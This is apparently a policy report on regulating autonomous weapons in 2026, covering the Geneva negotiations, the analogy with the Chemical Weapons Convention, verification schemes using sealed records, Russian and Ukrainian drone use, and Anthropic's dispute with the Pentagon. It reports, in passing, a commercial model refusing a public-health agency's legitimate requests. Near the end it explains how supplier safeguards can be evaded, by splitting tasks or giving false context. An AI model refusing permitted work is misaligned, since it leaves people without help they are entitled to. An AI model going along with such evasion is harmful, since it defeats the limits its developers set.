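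When the contractor's lawyers review the munition, they need to know which images the company used for training and where the model tends to fail. The AI Act requires detailed technical documentation for high-risk systems, but counting traffic is probably not a high-risk use, so the company may never have written the records the lawyers need.

When the model returns to civilian use, even temporarily, recital 24 makes the new user responsible for ensuring that it complies with the Act, unless it already does. If the fire service only wants to see through smoke, it may need to do little to comply. If it uses the model to decide which emergency gets help first, the use becomes high-risk and requires documentation that the contractor may be unable to supply because the army's training images are secret.

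If a police force borrows the model instead, the rules could depend on how the government describes the operation, because the AI Act covers law enforcement but not national security. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover a peacetime operation that the Act excludes.

### The general purpose criterion

States negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, had a similar problem. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, but manufacturers need it to make plastics. A list of banned substances would have harmed industry if it included phosgene and left a known weapon lawful if it didn't. It would also have missed any poison invented later.

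The drafters solved this with a general purpose criterion, which prohibits a technology according to its intended purpose and leaves peaceful uses lawful. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A plastics factory may therefore hold tonnes of phosgene, while a small laboratory with the same amount would have to explain what it was for. The convention's lists of chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check, but a chemical can be a prohibited weapon without appearing on any of them.

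Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, a rule on human control applies to technology that nobody has invented yet and leaves civilian research alone. But the convention forbids a purpose, while a rule on human control accepts the purpose of attacking an enemy and regulates how people pursue it. Two armies could use the same software with the same intention of destroying tanks, yet only one might comply with the rule, because it gives its officers the time and information to judge each attack.

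The quantity test has no counterpart in software either. Tonnes of a poison in the wrong place are evidence of a plan to use it as a weapon. Counting copies of a model provides little such evidence, because anyone with one copy can make more.

The Geneva characterisation of autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on what a system can do rather than on its purpose, as the chair confirmed in a United Nations transcript. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid it by declaring that a weapon with an auto-fire mode was intended for manual use. A law that applied the same test to AI in general would cover a great many civilian products, since almost any good vision model could guide a weapon. The test is workable in Geneva because it applies only to systems that include a weapon.

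The general purpose criterion would fit a prohibition better than a control requirement. If states banned autonomous weapons that attack people, as the ICRC proposes, they could also forbid anyone to develop software for that purpose. A person-detection model banned from such weapons would remain lawful in a car that brakes for pedestrians. Weapons permitted under human control would still need rules on what the humans do.

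The Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests that states can regulate more than the use of a weapon without burdening civilian science. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them. The chemical industry continues to operate because, from development onward, the prohibition depends on the purpose the chemicals are intended for.

### Is a rule on use too late?

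Supporters of rules on use argue that these rules protect research and trade, which is also the aim of guiding principle (j). Some participants wanted broader protection. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* includes a provision that states should not hamper "civilian and military research and development" in this area. The word "military" would extend the principle's protection beyond developers of civilian AI to developers of autonomous weapons.

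Critics reply that a rule on use comes too late, because developers have already settled much of what makes control possible. Pakistan made this argument on 2 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The draft asked people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that an attack would be lawful. They can do this only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and their judgement is reliable only if the weapon behaves that way consistently. Investigators can hold someone accountable afterwards only if the weapon has left records they can follow and understand. Pakistan therefore saw predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as the link between the rules on human judgement and the rules on accountability. The ICRC likewise considered the draft's requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful control.

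At the same session, governments discussed how far to regulate development. The draft ended with a clause under which states should take all of the draft's elements into account in the "design, development and use" of LAWS. The chair had moved the clause to the end to make clear that it covered the whole text. Brazil considered it fundamental to keeping the development of these weapons in line with IHL, and Ireland and Switzerland also supported it. Belgium wanted stronger wording but was willing to specify which duties applied at which stage.

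The United States, Russia and Israel asked for the clause to be deleted. The United States said it was unclear what the clause required of states, and that telling them merely to take legal obligations into account would weaken those obligations. Russia thought the clause repeated the one on legal reviews, which already covered development. Israel objected that the text mixed legal duties with recommended practices, and that some elements did not make sense at every stage. For example, it did not see why states should take the provisions on legal reviews into account when using a weapon.

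These criticisms of the drafting are fair, and Belgium's offer would have partly answered them. None of the three governments argued that the clause would burden civilian AI. According to the UN transcript, Russia even proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report, under which states must consider the risk of civilian casualties "during the design, development, testing, and deployment" of these weapons. Russia evidently did not object to mentioning development in itself.

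The clause was apparently still in the draft on 3 September, when the chair told delegations that he had adjusted its wording. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text no longer referred to design and development.

### What the deletion changes

The clause covered the development of autonomous weapons, not of AI. Because "development" can refer to either, the clause looks more threatening to civilian research than it was.

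The CCW has regulated weapon design before. Ireland pointed out that the convention's amended protocol on landmines, agreed in 1996, contains engineering requirements that general IHL does not. Anti-personnel mines must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. No more than 10 per cent of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. These rules required no changes from makers of steel, plastics or timers unless they supplied mines. A requirement that an autonomous weapon switch itself off after a set time would affect a university's vision laboratory just as little. Protecting civilian research is therefore a poor reason to remove design requirements from the text.

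A rule on use can still influence design, because users need suitable equipment. If commanders must limit where and for how long a weapon operates, the army has to buy one that allows such limits, and somebody has to design it. The deletion probably matters little for features that a buyer can specify and test.

The separation between military use and civilian development matters more for features that nobody can add afterwards. If the developer kept no record of the training data, a later rule cannot recreate that record, and an officer cannot make an opaque model explainable by studying its manual. Users cannot change a finished model's error rate either, but they can limit the model to settings where tests have shown that rate to be acceptable. Critics of the separation are therefore right about records and explanations but only partly right about reliability.

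Israel's position illustrates why development is hard to leave out. According to another United Nations transcript, Israel said in an earlier session that week that people can exercise human judgement through system design as well as through mission planning and activation. The frigate's missile defence is an example, since much of the control lies in what the designers allowed the system to attack. If a government counts design as part of human judgement, it is odd that the agreed text has no clause applying the requirements to design. Britain warned in the same session that a narrow focus on one point in the life cycle would miss an important category of control.

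Some obligations on development remain. Parties to the First Additional Protocol must review a new weapon's legality while they study and develop it, not only when they adopt it. Guiding principle (g), which all the CCW's parties accepted in 2019, calls for risk assessment and mitigation in the design, development and testing of any weapon that uses emerging technology. Governments have plenty of authority to build control in from the start, but the 2026 text is now a weaker basis for criticising those that do not.

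The other deleted clause would have banned making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It was the part of the draft closest to the chemical convention's approach, since it covered production but not civilian technology. Türkiye objected that IHL governs the use of weapons, and that bans on production belong in specific treaties like those on chemical weapons and landmines. France and Sweden supported the aim but worried about its effect on legitimate research, such as work on protection against these weapons. South Korea wanted an exception for producing small quantities for research and training, as in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The December draft had contained such an exception, so meeting this objection did not require deleting the whole clause.

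India argued that the text did not need both clauses because the one on design and development already covered much of the same concern, but in the end the text had neither. On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that the clause might return in later negotiations. That afternoon, according to another transcript, Cuba, the Philippines, New Zealand and Chile regretted its removal, and New Zealand thought the group could still have found less prescriptive wording.

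Delegations will have a chance to try. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the November conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Russia, Israel and the United States can block the two clauses again. Drafters could meet some of their objections by removing overlap with other clauses and clarifying the wording. Israel's objection to the manufacturing clause is harder to meet because Israel wants the text to cover only the use of these weapons.

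### Who bears the cost

Rules on human control place some burden on civilian AI. An army that must understand its weapon will ask its software supplier for test results, training records and warnings about known failures. A company that also sells to hospitals or cities may have to create documents that its other customers never wanted, or maintain a separate military version. Türkiye stated that nothing in the Geneva report requires anyone to share source code or training data, which shows that governments expect such requests. The United Arab Emirates wanted the text to protect commercial secrets when states exchange information about their legal reviews.

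The costs of rules on human control fall mainly on companies that choose to supply armed forces, which can include them in their prices. A university or start-up with no military customers does not bear them. This is a strong argument for such rules, since a restriction on AI development would impose costs on all AI developers.

The arrangement works less well when there is no contract. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, an army can build it into a weapon without contacting the developer. Nobody owes the army any documents, so it must test the model thoroughly itself or not use it. One civil-society delegation asked the Geneva group to consider how states should oversee software developers, data providers and research institutions that contribute to these weapons, but it did not propose new duties for the companies.

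The greater harm may fall on soldiers and civilians near the target. When the law does not regulate development, operators have to use the system in fewer places or check its output more slowly to make up for whatever the developers left out. If commanders accept neither, the operators supervise a system they do not understand. A rule on use protects people only if it also requires an army to refuse a product that its operators cannot control.

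### How free civilian AI is in late 2026

Civilian AI falls outside military rules but is still regulated. In the United States, developers are subject to ordinary law, such as product liability and discrimination law, and to a growing number of state AI laws. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

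The EU constrains civilian AI more. Its AI Act has banned certain uses since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring, and developers of general-purpose models have had to meet documentation and copyright requirements since August 2025. The heavier requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for some products until August 2028. The Act mostly exempts research before a product reaches the market.

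China strictly regulates the content that AI services provide to the public. Providers of public chatbots and similar services must keep prohibited content out of their systems' answers and label AI-generated material. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo security assessments. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop it without offering a service to the public in China.

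Civilian developers therefore face constraints in all three places, but these mostly concern products, public services and the risks of the largest models. None of the three governments limits how accurately a civilian model may recognise vehicles, and a developer who improves that accuracy for traffic counts may also improve a future weapon.

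## How dual-use technology limits compliance and verification

If states required an operator to select every target a drone attacks, the rule would be clear. But a state could break it with little risk of exposure, because compliant and non-compliant drones may contain exactly the same parts.

### From a commercial part to an unsupervised weapon

A drone that recognises targets needs an airframe, a camera, a small computer and software. Manufacturers openly sell the hardware to companies that build robots or security cameras. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer therefore prefers the word "diffusion" to "proliferation". Nuclear technology proliferates from a few suppliers that governments can watch, whereas autonomy spreads in all directions from many sources.

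Software spreads even more easily than hardware. Training a program to recognise military trucks takes images and skill, but once it works on one drone, an engineer can copy it onto a thousand others without needing either.

Removing human supervision may be the smallest step in developing an autonomous weapon. In a typical supervised design, the software draws a box around each vehicle the camera sees and scores how closely it resembles a target. The operator only has to pick a box, and the drone steers itself to impact. If an engineer adds an instruction to attack the box with the highest score, the drone no longer needs the operator. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) predicted that such a conversion "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". The drone looks the same afterwards, and an engineer can reverse the change the night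 before an inspection.

Making a converted weapon work well is harder than converting it. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need long testing under autonomous control, on a scale that would be hard to hide. This is plausible for a swarm designed to sink warships, but less so for a cheap drone, which an army at war can test in combat.

### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

Russian drones seem to have chosen their own final targets when they hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports this and identifies the drones as Molniyas. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

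Investigators inferred from wreckage that the Molniya drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen or so flying together transmitted a radio signal. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They could also see code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

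The evidence is good but one-sided, since it comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. It is also unclear what the software decided. According to Meduza, investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it picks out something to hit, such as a propane tank. A lawyer could argue that the operator selected the target by choosing the station, in which case the drone might fall outside the characterisation that states agreed in Geneva two months later. If the station was a civilian object, attacking it was unlawful however the drone found the tank.

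Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that a Ukrainian unit had already killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones, in a test two years before the article appeared. Ukrainian brigades also fly the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), it can recognise a target, lock on to it and steer to impact, with or without a pilot.

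Most drones in the Ukraine war still have a pilot for most of the flight. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will operate together within a few years.

Commercial computers have turned up in many other Russian weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database of foreign parts found in wreckage. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, reports nine records of Nvidia components in the database's 13 November version. The components came from weapons including the Lancet loitering munition, the V2U and Geran-2 attack drones and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. The records do not show how many modules Russia has used,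 and a module in a missile may only help it to navigate.

### Why jamming rewards removing the operator

A piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. An enemy can jam these signals with radio noise, and the link often fails on the final approach, when the drone flies low and is closest to the jammers. The least drastic remedy is to let the operator choose a target from a distance and have software fly the final approach. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes this as the usual arrangement and doubts that armies would want full autonomy even where it is technically possible. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026), citing an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment, reports that the country's drones can complete a mission after losing contact with their operator.

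This arrangement still requires a working link until the operator has chosen a target. If jamming starts before then, a drone that can choose its own target continues, while one that depends on the operator is wasted. Removing the link altogether has other advantages. Three days before the petrol station attack, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might escape conventional drone detectors, many of which pick up radio signals that these drones do not send. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that weapons without operators may also help an army that is short of soldiers.

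An army may have an incentive to use autonomous drones even if the software is worse than a pilot at choosing targets. In a hypothetical example, an army launches 100 piloted drones and jamming stops 70. The other 30 hit the targets their pilots chose. With autonomous drones, 90 get through but a third of those pick the wrong object, so they hit 60 proper targets and 30 wrong ones. A commander who counts only destroyed targets will choose the autonomous drones, despite the harm to people in or near the 30 wrong objects.

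Human control is still possible under jamming. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot block, although the cable limits their range and can snag or break. Planners can also set limits before launch, such as a small area and a short search, which work without a link. A human-control rule would favour these options. An army under pressure will be tempted to skip them, and its enemy would find it hard to prove that it had done so.

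### What downloadable models change

Developers of some large AI models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. An army that cannot use the best closed models can therefore download another model, though it may be somewhat less capable.

Some military work resembles what AI models already do in offices: translating intercepted messages, searching reports for names and places, drafting plans, probing computer networks and writing software, including software for drones. Suppliers' terms of use and monitoring offer little protection when a model can be downloaded, because the developer never sees what the copy does. Closed models can also be misused, but their developers can at least notice it. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Russian operators had handed espionage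 and weapons work to AI agents.

Downloadable language models have little to do with the Molniya drone's choice of a propane tank as a target. A drone needs a small, fast program that recognises a few kinds of object on a cheap computer, and engineers could build one long before the current large models existed. A language model also does not supply explosives, airframes, recent images of the enemy's vehicles or secret intelligence about where they are. Benchmark scores are little guide to how a model copes with camouflage and forged messages. Restricting the publication of large models might slow an opponent's intelligence staff, but it would not affect the opponent's drones.

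### What an inspector could check

An inspector can count drones, measure them and look for bomb racks. These checks would be enough to verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, a task Gubrud and Altmann considered straightforward. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, concedes that around 40 countries own armed uncrewed aircraft and will not give them up soon. A rule on human control would leave these aircraft in service, and, as Sauer argued, inspecting them from the outside reveals little about compliance.

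Inspectors could ask to read the control software, but Altmann expects armed forces to consider this much too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the code contained no autonomous mode, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. A missing antenna, as on the Molniya, is a rare outward sign that nobody could have been steering the weapon, but the presence of an antenna doesn't prove that somebody was.

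The chemical weapons treaty covers materials that are easier to inspect than the technology behind autonomous weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the main tools of the OPCW, which enforces the treaty. The table compares what each tool achieves at a chemical plant with what it could achieve for autonomous weapons.

| Tool | At a chemical plant | For an autonomous weapon |
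|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The owner reports how much of each listed chemical it makes and trades | A state could report its types of drone, but inspectors could not confirm what software each will run |
| Auditing records | Missing material shows up as a difference between what came in and what went out | Copying a program leaves nothing missing |
| Sampling | Traces of a poison can remain on equipment | A copy of the software shows what was installed that day |
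| Surprise ("challenge") inspection | A plant is hard to dismantle at short notice | An engineer can replace the software in minutes |

Inspection has limits even for chemicals. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. But inspectors applying the general purpose criterion can at least measure quantities and test for residues.

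Several later proposals involve inspecting data centres instead of weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests visits to check which chips a centre uses and whether it keeps to agreed limits on computing, with surprise inspections modelled on the OPCW's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection feasible now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

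These proposals are mainly meant for the largest models, which need thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers rules on such models, acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Even a good inspection system could miss a violation that needs little computing. Data-centre inspections might help to enforce a limit on large military models, but even a complete count of chips would not show whether an officer reads the targets a model produces.

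### Sealed records of human decisions

Since nobody can prove in advance that a weapon will not attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Sauer also belongs. Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. It would work as follows:

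1. The operator's console stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of this record and the time of the order to attack.
3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
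4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. If the organisation later questions an attack, the state hands over the record and the inspectors calculate its hash again.

The record passes if it meets two conditions:

*hash of the record handed over = hash collected earlier*

*time of the order < time of firing*

Meeting the first condition shows that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it. Meeting the second shows that the order could have caused the shot. The code on the weapon also shows that the weapon was in contact with that console.

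Altmann's 2024 version adds that the organisation could choose attacks at random, or pick suspicious ones, such as an attack by more groups of drones than a plausible number of operators could control. Random checks need not be numerous. If a share *f* of attacks had no human order and inspectors examine *n* attacks, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If one attack in a hundred breaks the rule, inspectors who check 100 attacks have a 63 per cent chance of finding a violation, and those who check 300 have a 95 per cent chance. This assumes that every attack leaves a record and that inspectors can recognise a violation when they see it.

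Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for a stricter rule than the one in the Geneva text. They wanted a person to decide on each use of force, except in some defensive systems, and to have enough information to do so without relying on the machine's assessment. Under the Geneva text, limits that a crew sets before launch can be enough. A similar device could seal those limits so inspectors could later compare the permitted area, duration and targets with what the weapon did.

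The records might be just as useful for decision-support software. A sealed record that began when a recommendation appeared on the screen could supply evidence that is missing from the dispute over Gaza and that inspecting the software could not provide.

### Secrecy, false records and lost drones

Armed forces have good reasons to keep such records secret, because the video shows how well their sensors work and sometimes where their soldiers are. Altmann proposes that the organisation ask for a record only when it no longer matters to the fighting, after months but probably not much more than a year. That may be too soon in a war that lasts several years. The times stored with the codes would also show a thief how many attacks a force had made and when, although Gubrud and Altmann thought anyone who stole the codes would obtain only "strings of gibberish".

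Forgery is a more fundamental problem. The hash proves only that a record has not changed, and the record could have been false from the start. An army could have a soldier click on whatever the weapon had already chosen, and the video would show the soldier giving the order. An unregistered drone without a glass box would leave no record. Gubrud and Altmann claimed only that their evidence trail would be difficult to forge, and in 2024 Altmann still listed cheating among the questions that researchers need to study systematically.

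Drones that destroy themselves in the attack, as most small attack drones in Ukraine do, also destroy their glass boxes. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, but that depends on the link that the enemy is jamming. If the link fails after the operator has locked on to a target, the console can show which target the operator chose but not whether the drone hit it.

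An army can also hide violations among records lost in combat. If jamming and enemy fire destroy 10 per cent of records, inspectors who check 300 attacks should expect about 30 missing records. If the army also makes 1 per cent of its attacks without human orders and reports those records as lost, they should expect about 33. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring a surviving console record for every launch, because consoles are destroyed less often than drones. An army that cheated would then have to forge records and involve more people who might reveal the violation.

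Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* relies on records to catch particular violations, and on inspections and national intelligence to reveal any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. The argument is stronger for a surprise attack by thousands of advanced weapons than for the use of a few Molniya drones a week, which may also kill civilians. Engineers could test whether the scheme works without any state having to accept all of it. As Altmann recommends, they could build glass boxes and try to cheat them in exercises.

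### Export controls, exchanges of information and investigations

Governments have so far relied more on restricting hardware than software. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, explains that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, so efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on chips.

Export controls on small computing modules can be easy to evade. Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in March 2022. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that most of the companies shipped only once, so blacklisting a company after a shipment may achieve nothing. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle for a similar total since the full-scale invasion. Most of these products may have gone to civilian users, but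 1 per cent of $108 million would buy more than 2,000 modules at $500 each.

Controls can still raise prices, cause delays and make supplies unreliable. They probably work better on the large data-centre chips that buyers need by the thousand than on a module small enough to fit in a pocket. They also do nothing to promote human control, because a sales ban deprives an army of the module whether the army wants to help its operators or replace them.

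Confidence-building measures, through which states voluntarily reduce suspicion, are easier to obtain. Altmann suggests exchanging photographs and dimensions of remotely controlled weapons and admitting observers to exercises. European states already exchange comparable information on tanks under the Vienna Document. States could also seal records of their attacks before any treaty exists and leave the codes with a trusted intermediary. A state accused of an autonomous attack could then release the record and prove that it was not written afterwards. These measures mostly help honest states reassure each other, because a state with something to hide would not take part.

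Incident investigations have produced the best public evidence so far. The Zaporizhzhia inquiry needed no access to Russia because some of the drones failed to explode. It also depended on Russia leaving the modules unencrypted, a mistake it can easily correct. An international team would be more credible than Ukraine's own experts, and it could do more if states had to keep records of what their weapons detected and did. The traceability requirement that negotiators removed from the Geneva text would have supported this record-keeping duty.

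### Armed groups

None of these measures was designed for non-state armed groups. International humanitarian law binds these groups when they fight in an armed conflict, but they do not admit inspectors, and they can afford a module that costs a few hundred dollars. Autonomy could also remove their need to train pilots and protect them from anyone tracing the radio signal.

Armed groups still need explosives, images to train the software and somewhere to test it. A group that cares whether it hits a tank or a bus may find a human pilot more dependable for some time. A group that wants to kill civilians needs much less accuracy, and a rule on human control would not restrain it, since a person who deliberately chooses a crowd has exercised control. Criminal law, policing and controls on explosives are more relevant to such groups. Gubrud and Altmann would require every state to criminalize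 forbidden autonomous attacks under its own law, which would at least let courts punish those who are caught.

### Rules that bind without inspectors

Opponents of regulation can cite the US National Security Commission on AI, which judged arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann quotes this judgment and replies that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing a treaty they disliked for other reasons.

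Rules on how soldiers fight can work without inspections, and most have never had them. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has a system for checking compliance. Nobody inspects an army's proportionality assessments either. When such rules work, it is because officers teach them, commanders give orders that reflect them, and soldiers who break them may face a court.

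The comparison is only partly convincing. Those weapons gave armies little advantage, while a drone that can operate despite jamming gives them a great deal. Those weapons also leave injuries that a doctor can recognise as evidence of a violation, whereas an autonomous attack does not. Altmann is right that when cheating brings an advantage and nobody can detect it, even states that would prefer to comply may cheat out of fear.

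The fear that an enemy will secretly break the rules is a stronger argument against promising to give up a useful weapon than against a duty to use it carefully. An army must already verify its targets whether or not its enemy does. If human judgement is part of that duty, an enemy's secret violations do not excuse the army's own. Commanders can also enforce the rule without foreign inspectors, because they can inspect their own software, logs and video. This depends on the army choosing to keep the records that a military prosecutor would need to investigate, for example, why a drone struck a bus.

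## Conditions that commercial AI developers place on military use

A company that sells AI to an army can make human control a condition of sale, even if the army's government does not require it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense broke with the AI developer Anthropic over two conditions, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The court records describe in unusual detail what a supplier can demand and how little it can do to check that its demands are met.

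### What a supplier can enforce and detect

A supplier can forbid a use in the contract. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It can run the model on servers its staff can access instead of giving the customer a copy, and ask for records of how the customer uses the model.

Secrecy makes developers' conditions harder to enforce, because armed forces do classified work on networks cut off from the public internet, and only people with a security clearance may see what happens there.

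| Means | What it can achieve | What the supplier still cannot detect on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Forbids a use and gives grounds to end the contract | A breach, unless someone reports it |
| Trained refusals | Block some requests wherever the model runs | Whether the user described the situation truthfully |
| Classifiers | Flag or block suspicious requests | Tasks split into harmless-looking parts, or anything at all if only the customer sees the results |
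| Deployment on central servers only | Keeps the model out of a drone that has no link | What other software does with the model's answers |
| Usage records | Show how often people use the model, and for what | How carefully an officer checked an answer before acting on it |

Anthropic relied almost entirely on its contract with the department to limit military use of its model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see the department's requests to Claude, and could not alter or shut down a copy once the department had it. A filter gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the filter could not block anything. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

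Better access would reveal only part of the human role. For the two reviewers in the earlier example, who had 96 seconds for each target, a log of requests to the model would look the same whether they studied each target or approved them all without looking. If they recorded their approvals in the same software, the log would also show that timing, but not what they looked at on other screens.

The drawback of trained refusals is that they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. If a model instead accepts a request because an officer promises to approve each strike, it cannot check whether the officer does so.

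### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials raised no security concern about these exclusions at the time, and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

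In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made an "any lawful use" clause compulsory in the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

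Amodei applied the condition on weapons only to those that take people "out of the loop entirely", so the department could still use Claude to support decisions. Claude was part of the Maven targeting platform, where it sorted and analysed information, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. An officer who approved Maven's recommendations without reading them would not have breached Anthropic's terms.

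Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential.

The department's reasons for fighting so hard are not obvious, because its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. One explanation is that the two sides defined those terms differently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the department's proposed compromise came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

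The department also objected to a company having any say. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time to request exceptions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

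On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. His formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. *A statement from Dario Amodei* interprets it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

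### Two laws and two rulings

The department had imposed the measures under two laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. One of the laws, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this description, because the law targets covert acts and the company had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and relied instead on the risk that the company would "poison" a future version.

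The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use old versions forever. It had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depends on Anthropic's conduct, whatever its motives.

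This reasoning could affect any supplier that builds a human-control requirement into its model. Training a model to refuse to direct a weapon denies the customer a function, and under the majority's reading it doesn't matter that the supplier does so openly and for safety. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

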